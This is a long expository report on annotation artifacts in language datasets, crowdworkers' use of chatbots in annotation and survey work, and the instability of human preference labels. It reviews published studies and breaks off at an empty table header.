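*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) counted words that give away the label in SNLI. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" was in a contradiction 88% of the time, since a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" was in a contradiction 84% of the time, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

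Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the sentences workers wrote, without the premises. It chose the correct label for 67% of SNLI's test sentences, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a similar dataset with premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. No single word accounts for these results, because workers used many different shortcuts and the classifier combined them. Of the five words most closely associated with contradiction in SNLI, the most frequent appeared in only 3.2% of contradictions.

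Sentence length was another clue to the label. Half of SNLI's neutral sentences had nine or more words, because workers often added a reason or a purpose, such as selling sticks "to help provide for her family". Entailed sentences were shorter, and 8.8% of them used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other sentences.

These clues made models look better than they were. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sentences into those their classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong. A leading model that used both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The 72.7% isn't a pure measure of understanding either, because some of the second group may be harder, and in others the usual clues point to the wrong label. Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. If a researcher removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would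 become a sign that a sentence was not a contradiction.

### Is writing itself the cause?

Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, which allows a rough comparison between sentences that workers wrote and sentences that came from elsewhere. On six of the ten, a model given no premises clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Relative to that baseline, the gains were largest for SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote the sentences to order. In five others, software or researchers supplied the sentences and people only labelled them. The model gained nothing on three of those and about five or six points on the other two.

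That pattern suggests that writing is a cause, but Poliak and colleagues saw no consistent trend across methods of building datasets. Software introduced artifacts into one dataset by swapping words for supposed synonyms. This produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", and bad grammar became a sign that the second sentence did not follow from the first.

On another dataset, the model reached 86.6% accuracy without the premises, 21 points above the baseline, partly by using general knowledge. It correctly labeled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false, which doesn't require a premise. High accuracy without the premises therefore doesn't prove that a dataset has artifacts, and researchers have to check which words the model relied on.

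### The habits of individual writers

An instruction affects everyone who reads it, but each writer also has their own habits. These habits matter more when a few people write most of a dataset, which is common because researchers like to keep their best workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science facts) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

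They first trained BERT, a language model released by Google, with and without a code identifying the writer of each example. Then, to test the model on new writers, they picked five groups of five less productive writers from each dataset and kept each group's examples out of the training data. They compared the model's accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size.

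| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change on unseen groups of writers, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets when the author of each question was known, although this information should not help anyone answer the question. The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains were statistically significant.

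A model could also identify writers from their text alone. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers in each dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for MNLI's top writers.

The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA, the most striking figure in the study, comes from a very small test. That group of writers wrote 0.8% of the dataset, or about 44 questions, so 23 points is roughly ten questions. The results also varied considerably between training runs. The better evidence is that accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by at least 12 points for all five groups. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, it fell for some groups and rose for others.

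Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers had written harder questions. For each of the most productive writers in turn, they held back all the writer's examples, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data while keeping its total size the same. This should have made little difference if the questions were just hard. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, however, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. This is good evidence that the model was learning something specific to each writer, which may have included favourite topics as well as style.

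On MNLI the same change made almost no difference, so difficulty probably explains most of the variation between its writers. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI is more robust because it is much larger and its most productive writers wrote a smaller share of it. Most of its artifacts are habits that many workers share, such as using "never" in contradictions, so a test set written by new workers would contain them too.

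InstructGPT's training data was more like OpenBookQA, with a small group of people each writing many examples. If OpenAI's 40 or so contractors had contributed equally to the 11,295 prompts that contractors wrote for demonstrations, each would have written about 280. The average OpenBookQA writer produced 65 questions. A few people could therefore have had a large influence on InstructGPT, though these figures don't show that it learned anyone's habits.

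### Examples that everyone copies

The instructions for SNLI contained one worked example, which paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral sentence. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely associated with entailment in the finished dataset, and that neutral sentences often stated a purpose, like catching a stick. They think workers picked up these patterns from the example.

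Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this kind of copying in 14 datasets, most of them made up of questions. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and searched for it in the data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of what the workers wrote.

Those averages make the problem look worse than it is, because some of the patterns are very broad. In several datasets the pattern was "What" followed by a word like "is" or "did", which would be common in almost any set of questions. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that they had no naturally occurring questions of the same kinds to compare with, so in this report's terms they had samples from c but not from c*.

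They got closer to an answer with a small experiment, in which 10 graduate students wrote questions for two of the datasets, using the instructions with and without the examples. Questions for one dataset had to ask how long an event lasted, and questions for the other had to test whether a reader can tell which words in a passage refer to the same person or thing. The table gives the share of questions that followed the pattern in the examples.

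| | "How long…" | "What is the name…" |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the instructions | 100% | 36% |
| Questions in the published test data | 88% | 60% |
| Students who saw the examples | 68% | 32% |
| Students who saw no examples | 38% | 8% |

The last row gives an idea of what people write without examples. "How long" is an obvious way to ask about duration, so not every such question is an artifact. The examples raised the share of "How long" questions by 30 points and the share of "What is the name" questions by 24. They also reduced the number of patterns from 10 to 4 in the first task and from 9 to 5 in the second. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 10 participants, all specialists in language technology. The published data followed the patterns even more closely than the students did, perhaps because paid workers had more to lose if a reviewer rejected an unusual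 question.

Workers whose pay depends on acceptance may copy an example because it is the clearest available evidence of what the client wants, rather than out of laziness. Adding a few more examples may not help, since workers exaggerated the pattern even in some datasets that had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied and growing pool, so that no single pattern spreads to everyone.

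### The same sentences in two task formats

Task format can also affect how annotators interpret text they didn't write. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, had crowdworkers judge how the two sentences in each of about 1,200 neighbouring pairs were related. For example, one sentence might report that a group of senators assassinated Caesar, and the next that a new series of civil wars broke out. The second event could be a result of the first or just another event.

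In one format, workers inserted a linking phrase between two sentences, such as "consequently" or "in addition". In the other, they chose the beginning of a question and completed it so that one of the sentences was the answer, as in "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated…?" Ten workers judged each pair in each format, and the researchers converted the responses from both formats into the same set of labels.

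The two formats, inserting phrases and writing questions, had at least one label in common for 88% of the sentence pairs, counting only labels that two or more workers had given. But they produced exactly the same set of labels for only 6%. Each format had its own bias. Workers who inserted phrases chose "result" too often, in part because "as a result" reads naturally in many places. Workers who wrote questions too often decided that the second sentence gave more detail about the first, because they could build a question around a single phrase. Some also reversed the order of events, which the researchers attribute to a confusing question opening, "After what…".

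Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models mainly on labels from the linking-phrase format. A model trained without Wikipedia sentences predicted the most popular label for them 59% of the time when the test labels came from the same format. A model trained with Wikipedia sentences managed only 51% when the test labels came from the question format. The same was true for novels and for speeches in the European Parliament, so changing the format reduced accuracy more than changing the subject matter.

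The two formats also had separate groups of workers and different pay. Workers got £1.88 for a batch of linking phrases that took about 7 minutes, or roughly £16 an hour, and £2.50 for a batch of questions that took about 20 minutes, or £7.50 an hour. Workers in the question format also agreed with one another slightly less, which makes its labels harder to predict. Pay can't easily explain why "After what…" led people to reverse the order of events, but it may have contributed to the overall gap.

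Using both formats reduced the bias in some cases. On a standard set of expert labels, a model trained on the range of workers' answers was right 29% of the time with linking phrases alone and 41% when the researchers added answers from the question format. On expert labels for Wikipedia, however, it was right 70% of the time with linking phrases alone and 67% with both formats.

### Redesigning the task

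If instructions and formats cause artifacts, a better task should produce fewer. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested four changes to the usual inference task, in which workers write three sentences in empty boxes. They employed 19 professional annotators and collected 8,500 training examples with each version.

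One version replaced the single-sentence premise with a paragraph. Two others gave annotators text to edit, which was a copy of the premise in one and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the other. In the fourth, annotators saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true given only the first, then another that was false given only the first.

The researchers measured artifacts by training a model to guess labels from the written sentences alone. They measured each dataset's usefulness by training the RoBERTa model on it, then on eight other language tasks, and averaging the scores on those tasks. Without first training on any inference data, RoBERTa averaged 67.3.

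| Task | Labels guessed from the written sentence alone | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |

The fourth version had only two labels, so it isn't directly comparable. It also seemed to have weaker artifacts, but its average on the other tasks was just 69.2. When annotators wrote in empty boxes, 231 of 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. Having them edit a copy of the premise instead removed most of the link between negative words and contradiction.

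All four changes reduced artifacts but made the data less useful for training. The result held for a second model, though the differences were smaller. Bowman and colleagues suggest that empty boxes encourage a kind of creativity that is good for training, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is plausible because someone who edits a sentence has less to invent. However, an annotator's freedom can explain only part of the result, since annotators who had a whole paragraph to draw on still had empty boxes to fill. Bowman and colleagues also suggest that the new versions may be better for making tests, where artifacts do more harm.

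A more drastic change is to stop asking workers to write examples. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used software to find pairs of similar sentences in news articles and Wikipedia, or to translate a matching sentence from another language, and paid workers only to label the pairs. Labelling was cheaper than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many examples at the same target wage of $15 an hour.

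Words like "never" no longer predicted contradictions, but word overlap became a stronger clue to whether one sentence followed from the other. In the pairs from Wikipedia, the two sentences shared 53% of their words on average when one followed from the other and about 30% when it didn't, compared with 31% and 23% when workers wrote the sentences. A model could therefore do fairly well by counting shared words.

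The new data was also mostly worse for training. Training on it lowered RoBERTa's average score on five other tasks by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while training on data that workers had written changed it by between −0.5 and +0.3. BERT, an older model, showed little difference between the two. Using natural sentences did not make the data more useful. Nobody had written the news and Wikipedia sentences for an inference task, but software chose the pairs and left its own pattern in them.

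Training workers and giving them expert feedback worked better. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write multiple-choice questions under one of four procedures. Asking workers to explain their questions did not make the questions harder for models. When the researchers trained workers, sent them expert feedback on their questions, and kept those who did well, the gap between human and model performance was about twice as large as under the ordinary procedure, on questions whose answers people agreed on unanimously. Feedback from other crowdworkers did not have this effect.

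The study measured how hard the questions were, but not how natural they were or how many artifacts they had. Regular feedback from experts also teaches workers what those experts like, and may replace an accidental pattern with a deliberate one. This is fine if the experts' preferences are clear and well justified.

Another approach, adversarial collection, rewards workers for writing examples that an existing model gets wrong. The best-known inference dataset of this kind is ANLI. Bowman and colleagues found that 8,500 examples sampled from ANLI's training data were slightly less useful for the other tasks than the same number from MNLI (70.5 compared with 71.0). This is a weak test of the method because that training data also includes all of SNLI and MNLI. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, only about one example in seven was adversarial.

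A model trained on the whole collection labelled 61.5% of ANLI's adversarial test examples correctly when given both sentences, and 53.2% when given only the one the worker had written. Random guessing would score 33%. The examples were hard, but the written sentences still contained plenty of clues to the correct label. One possible reason is that a trick that fools the model once will probably fool it again, so workers have an incentive to repeat it.

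### Long, open-ended responses

In all these writing experiments, people produced single sentences or questions. These are similar to InstructGPT's short demonstrations but very different from the tasks Katya got through Mercor, which each took hours.

Some of the mechanisms should carry over. A sample reply in the guidelines probably influences annotators the way a sample question does, so if every sample opens with sympathy and continues with a numbered list, many annotators will do the same. The MultiWOZ crowdworkers who repeated half the meaningful words of their briefs were writing whole conversations, which suggests that copying isn't limited to single sentences.

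The usual test for artifacts doesn't carry over, because a demonstration has no label to guess. A researcher could instead follow Schwartz and colleagues by giving annotators different instructions and training a classifier to tell the resulting replies apart. Its accuracy would be hard to interpret, though, because longer texts offer more evidence. Suppose that each word provides the same small, independent amount of evidence about which instructions the writer had. The classifier's accuracy would then be roughly

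Φ(k√n),

where n is the number of words, k is the strength of the evidence per word, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. A classifier that scores 64.5% on endings of about nine words would score about 96% on replies of 200 words, even though the writing had changed no more per word. Real words aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. It would be more useful to measure particular features, such as how many replies open with sympathy, with and without a given sample in the guidelines.

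In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined two public datasets of safety judgments, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which annotators compared chatbot replies. In one of their examples, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. A reply can be accurate about the possible causes, send the user to a doctor, or calm the user down, and an annotator has to decide which matters most. Buyl and colleagues conclude that annotators have too much freedom in such decisions and often use it arbitrarily.

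Sample replies would narrow annotators' freedom, but the experiment with graduate students suggests that they would also make annotators' writing more alike. Without samples, the data depends more on each annotator's habits, which is a problem if a few people write most of it. Both effects can occur in long replies, because the writer has to choose the length, order and tone as well as the content. Buyl and colleagues studied choices between finished replies, so their results don't measure how large either effect is when annotators write the replies themselves.

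## Annotators who submit text written by AI

An annotator who pastes the career prompt into a chatbot doesn't have to think of ideas or choose the reply's length, order or tone. The answer arrives in seconds, and a reviewer will probably accept it, since developers train chatbots to write what annotators approve of. Annotators who work fast usually have more replies rejected, but using AI prevents most of those rejections. In the invented piece-rate example, the hasty annotator had 15% rejected and earned $51.00 an hour. Someone who submitted a chatbot's reply every minute and had 2% rejected would earn $58.80.

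AI-written replies differ from hasty ones in kind as well as quality. A list like "Set new goals. Take a course" is dull, but it shows what first came to somebody's mind. A chatbot's list shows what the chatbot produces, which the developer could have learned more cheaply by asking the chatbot. If a share α of the replies comes from a chatbot, the dataset is a sample from

(1 − α) h(y | x, c) + α m(y | x),

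where h describes the replies people write themselves and m describes the chatbot's. Suppose that 20% of people would open with sympathy, that the chatbot does so 90% of the time, and that a third of the replies are the chatbot's. Then 43% of the dataset opens with sympathy. Different people's quirks partly cancel out in a large dataset, but one chatbot's quirks add up.

### Measured use and admitted use

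An early estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), dated June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. They also trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that predated ChatGPT and came from the same task. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as almost certainly so. Keystroke records supported the stricter count, because workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier attributed all five to people. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers had picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

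Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task that July with workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025, reports that estimates of AI use depended heavily on how it was measured. Among workers who had no instructions about AI, the classifier put the share of AI-written summaries at 27.6%, while 15.8% of workers admitted using ChatGPT. Only 10.9% left near-conclusive traces, such as an impossibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers left such traces, and just 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT.

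Other figures are entirely self-reported. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific users and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About 34% said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions, but Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that nobody checked this against behaviour. The figure is also the share of people who had ever used AI this way, not the share of answers written with its help. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, fewer than 10% used AI very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express a thought, and many users blamed unclear instructions.

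Xu and Malkin ran their own survey, on privacy and drones, in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use when someone copied a question and pasted in a fairly long passage from elsewhere, or pasted something into every open-ended answer. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI. On Prolific, 8% of participants met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, even though both groups had approval ratings above 98%. The Mechanical Turk figure is slightly lower in the table, which separates behaviour from admissions.

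| Task and platform | Date | Judged from text or behaviour | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | 33–46% | no figure |
| Summaries, Prolific | July 2023 | 11–28% | 16% |
| Drone survey, Prolific | Summer 2025 | 8% | 0% |
| Drone survey, Mechanical Turk | Summer 2025 | 80% | 39% |

The lower figure for Prolific in 2025 doesn't show that AI use fell, because the task and the method had changed and 8% was only four people. The figure for Mechanical Turk may be a poor measure of AI use among ordinary workers. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have been running many accounts.

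Suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. AI may have reduced their effort without making them faster.

Some responses may involve no person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. This shows that such fraud is possible, but not how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood doesn't distinguish between people who get help from AI and programs that answer alone. One coauthor of the reply works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

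The most careful estimate of how many survey respondents are AI agents comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They used five tests that AI agents often fail and people rarely do on respondents from seven platforms. The share who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found lower rates, flagging under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's detector. We can't learn much from either study about annotators who write part of a reply and get the rest from a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues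 acknowledge that their tests may miss them.

### What researchers do when they find it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had noticed it. These figures don't measure how many workers use AI. Researchers who had encountered the problem were probably more likely to respond, while others may have missed it in their own data.

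Nearly all of the 44 had expected AI use, and most of those had taken precautions. Ten had expected it but done nothing, five of them because they didn't know what to do. Researchers also had no settled practice for dealing with suspicious answers. More than half of the 44 excluded them, about a quarter kept them with a label, and six kept them without any special treatment. This matters for training data because 38 of the 100 had used crowdsourcing to train models. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey too.

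### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Most of this evidence comes from academic tasks that pay a dollar or two. The clearest account of AI use in commercial chatbot training is *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report by the technology news site 404 Media. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Contractors on one such project rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users.

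The documents prohibit contractors from using AI for their work. Those who review other contractors' work must not use it either, even for grammar or translation. They must also avoid AI detectors, which one document calls unreliable, and "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Mercor, the company that hired Katya, employed two of the three contractors. It told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

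The evidence for how often this happens comes from anonymous contractors. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Neither the documents nor Mercor's statement gives the number of people dismissed.

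Low pay may not fully explain why annotators submit text written by AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions reports that some of these assignments paid more than $50 an hour, although it doesn't say what the dismissed contractors earned.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person said they either chose replies at random, without paying attention, or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. If such annotators are rare, the effect on accuracy is indeed small. For example, if honest annotators pick the better reply 75% of the time and one annotator in 100 always reverses their own judgment, the overall figure falls only to 74.5%. But nobody knows how rare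 such people are, and this account, too, is anonymous and unconfirmed.

When an annotator asks a chatbot which reply is better, the preference label records the chatbot's judgment instead of the annotator's. This is less obvious than sabotage because the label looks careful and may agree with most people's choice.

### Dinner with Alan Turing

Xu and Malkin asked survey participants whom they would choose to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. The other 153 participants were more likely to choose a performer or someone they knew, such as a grandmother, and only one of them named a scientist or technologist.

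The survey also asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical suspected AI answer had 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. Yet the suspected AI answers were more similar to one another. Suspected AI users were also less likely to want their data deleted (11.1%, compared with 29.6% of the other participants). However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others from Prolific, so some of these differences may be due to the platform rather than AI use.

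Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, avoided that problem with a controlled experiment. They hired 38 writers through Upwork to write short essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT. The sessions produced 300 essays in total. Writers could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and the models contributed about a third of the text.

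The researchers then had a language model reduce every essay to its key points and grouped points with similar wording. By one of their measures, 94% of the points were distinct when people wrote alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT's effect was statistically significant. Writers used the two models about equally, so the most likely cause is InstructGPT's training on annotators' demonstrations and preferences, which GPT-3 lacked. The parts that people wrote themselves were no less varied than before. The overall effect was modest, but these writers wrote most of each essay themselves, whereas an annotator who submits a chatbot's whole reply contributes no variety of their own.

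AI-written summaries can be better than human ones even when they are less varied. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40.1% of the important terms from the original abstracts, compared with 31.2% for the rest. Veselovsky and colleagues used this measure because it had closely matched people's ratings of quality in earlier work. A reviewer who accepts only the best summaries would therefore tend to increase the share written by AI.

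AI-written answers can also hide what people think. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared chatbots' answers with those people gave to three surveys before ChatGPT's release. Zulkey reports that the people's answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The chatbots' answers were neutral and abstract. A dataset of them would be poor evidence of what those people valued, even though a developer wouldn't want a model to copy the hostility.

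### Warnings, blocks and false accusations

Asking people not to use AI helps a little if the request is explicit. In the Prolific experiment, telling workers to summarise the abstract "in your own words" made no significant difference. A direct request combined with an obstacle to copying reduced the classifier's estimate of AI use from 27.6% to about 16%. However, among summaries that the classifier attributed to people, those from workers who got the direct request kept fewer of the important terms.

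Blocking copy and paste has a similar drawback. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell from 83.7% to a lower bound of 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Some people who can't paste a chatbot's answer will apparently write a worse one themselves. The fall in AI use is also uncertain, because pasting had been the researchers' main evidence of AI use and the block removed it.

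AI-written submissions are easy to detect only when annotators are careless. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes survey answers containing phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." Detectors do worse on text without such obvious signs. One commercial product recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was far more accurate, but it needed human answers to the same task from before chatbots were common, which a developer with a new project won't have.

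When most annotators are honest, even a good test for AI use will wrongly flag many of them. Suppose 50 of a project's 1,000 annotators use AI, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 2.4% of everyone else, the rate among Zhang and colleagues' in-person participants. It will flag 45 AI users and about 23 honest annotators, so about a third of those flagged will be honest. Zhang and colleagues rejected some tests because more than 16% of the in-person participants failed them. In the same project, a test with a 16% error rate would flag 152 honest annotators.

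Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. The most common grounds for suspicion were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Style is particularly weak evidence against annotators, because chatbots learned to write partly from annotators' demonstrations. Someone who follows guidelines to write polite, balanced and well-organised replies may sound like a chatbot without having used one.

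One of the documents that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The reasoning is sound, but the rule leaves wrongly accused contractors with no specific evidence to rebut. A fairer procedure would be to investigate flagged work further, for example by asking the annotator to explain the reply or do a similar task under supervision, and to pay for the work in the meantime.

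### When AI help may be acceptable

Many researchers accept some use of AI by annotators. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked when its use was acceptable, only 14 of 120 respondents said never. About half accepted some uses, most often correcting grammar, and a third accepted it in studies of AI use. Veselovsky and colleagues also warn against equating AI use with cheating, and ask whether spellchecked text counts as synthetic.

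The case for letting annotators use AI is strongest when the developer wants facts. If a task is to extract a drug dose from a medical paper, the right answer doesn't depend on who finds it, and a chatbot may free the annotator to check more papers. But the annotator must then check the chatbot's answers, because otherwise the developer has no reason to pay an annotator for them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, annotators missed many of the errors in figures that an AI had supposedly extracted.

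Using AI for help with language is harder to judge. Many of InstructGPT's annotators were from the Philippines and Bangladesh, and a translation tool might let them express an opinion more exactly than they could in English. But Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning and voice. Such help is therefore riskier in tasks like writing demonstrations, where the developer wants to learn from the wording itself.

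People also use chatbots to write emails and reports outside annotation work, so a reply with some AI-written sentences may still be natural. But it doesn't show which words the person would have chosen on their own. Padmakumar and He used software that recorded whether the writer or the model supplied each character. A developer who openly allowed AI help could keep the same kind of record and leave the model's sentences out of any data meant to show how people write. Annotators would also have less reason to hide the help they got.

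## When a preference label does not record a preference

Even when a project keeps chatbots out, the person labeling a pair of replies may have no preference to report. Suppose one reply to the career prompt suggests a mentor and the other a course. The annotator doesn't care which is better, but the form requires an answer, so they pick the first. The reward model learns from this label exactly as it would from a label that recorded a firm preference.

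Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind training on preference labels: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many labels recovers what people want. Researchers have debated the third at length, including whether to average the views of people who disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues want them to start with the first two, because no method of combining labels can recover a preference that nobody had.

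In simplified notation, let θ be 1 if an annotator prefers the first reply, 0 if they prefer the second, and ∅ if they have no preference. The developer sees only the annotator's answer in context c, and that answer is 1 or 0 even when θ is ∅. The developer can't tell from a single answer whether the annotator has a preference, so they have to ask again, perhaps on another day or in other words, and see whether the answer changes.

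### No opinion, a new opinion or a faulty measurement

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who has no preference between two replies but picks the first because the form requires an answer is also giving a non-attitude.

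A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the evidence for such preferences in 1995. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. An annotator might prefer a practical career reply when thinking about the user's problem and a sympathetic one when thinking about the user's mood. Both considerations matter to the annotator, so either label contains some information, but neither records a settled view.

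A measurement artifact is an answer that reflects a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale or a reply that the annotator didn't read. It is a single answer, unlike an annotation artifact, which is a pattern across a dataset. The interface can also cause such faults. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that a reply may seem more reliable just because it appears faster.

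Annotators can also have firm preferences but interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the different interpretations. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, although clearer instructions might remove it.

### The same greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

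Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two public datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by recruiting 1,500 people through Prolific, paying them £9 an hour, and having them talk to 21 language models. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings in all.

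Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the differences in a typical person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation however large the differences are, so their size is more informative than the share above the threshold.

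Many of the PRISM pairs also had different replies. When Ghafouri and colleagues required both the prompts and the replies to match, the number of inconsistent pairs fell from 136 to 65. An appendix that uses a much wider pool of PRISM pairs reports an inconsistency rate of 55%, but this may be misleading for the same reason. PRISM participants rated up to four models' replies to each opening message, and attentive participants should score a good reply and a bad one differently.

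In the strictest test, which compared scores only when the person, prompt, reply and model were the same, 44 cases were inconsistent. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" after writing "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a model's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

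Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case by the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Type of message | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
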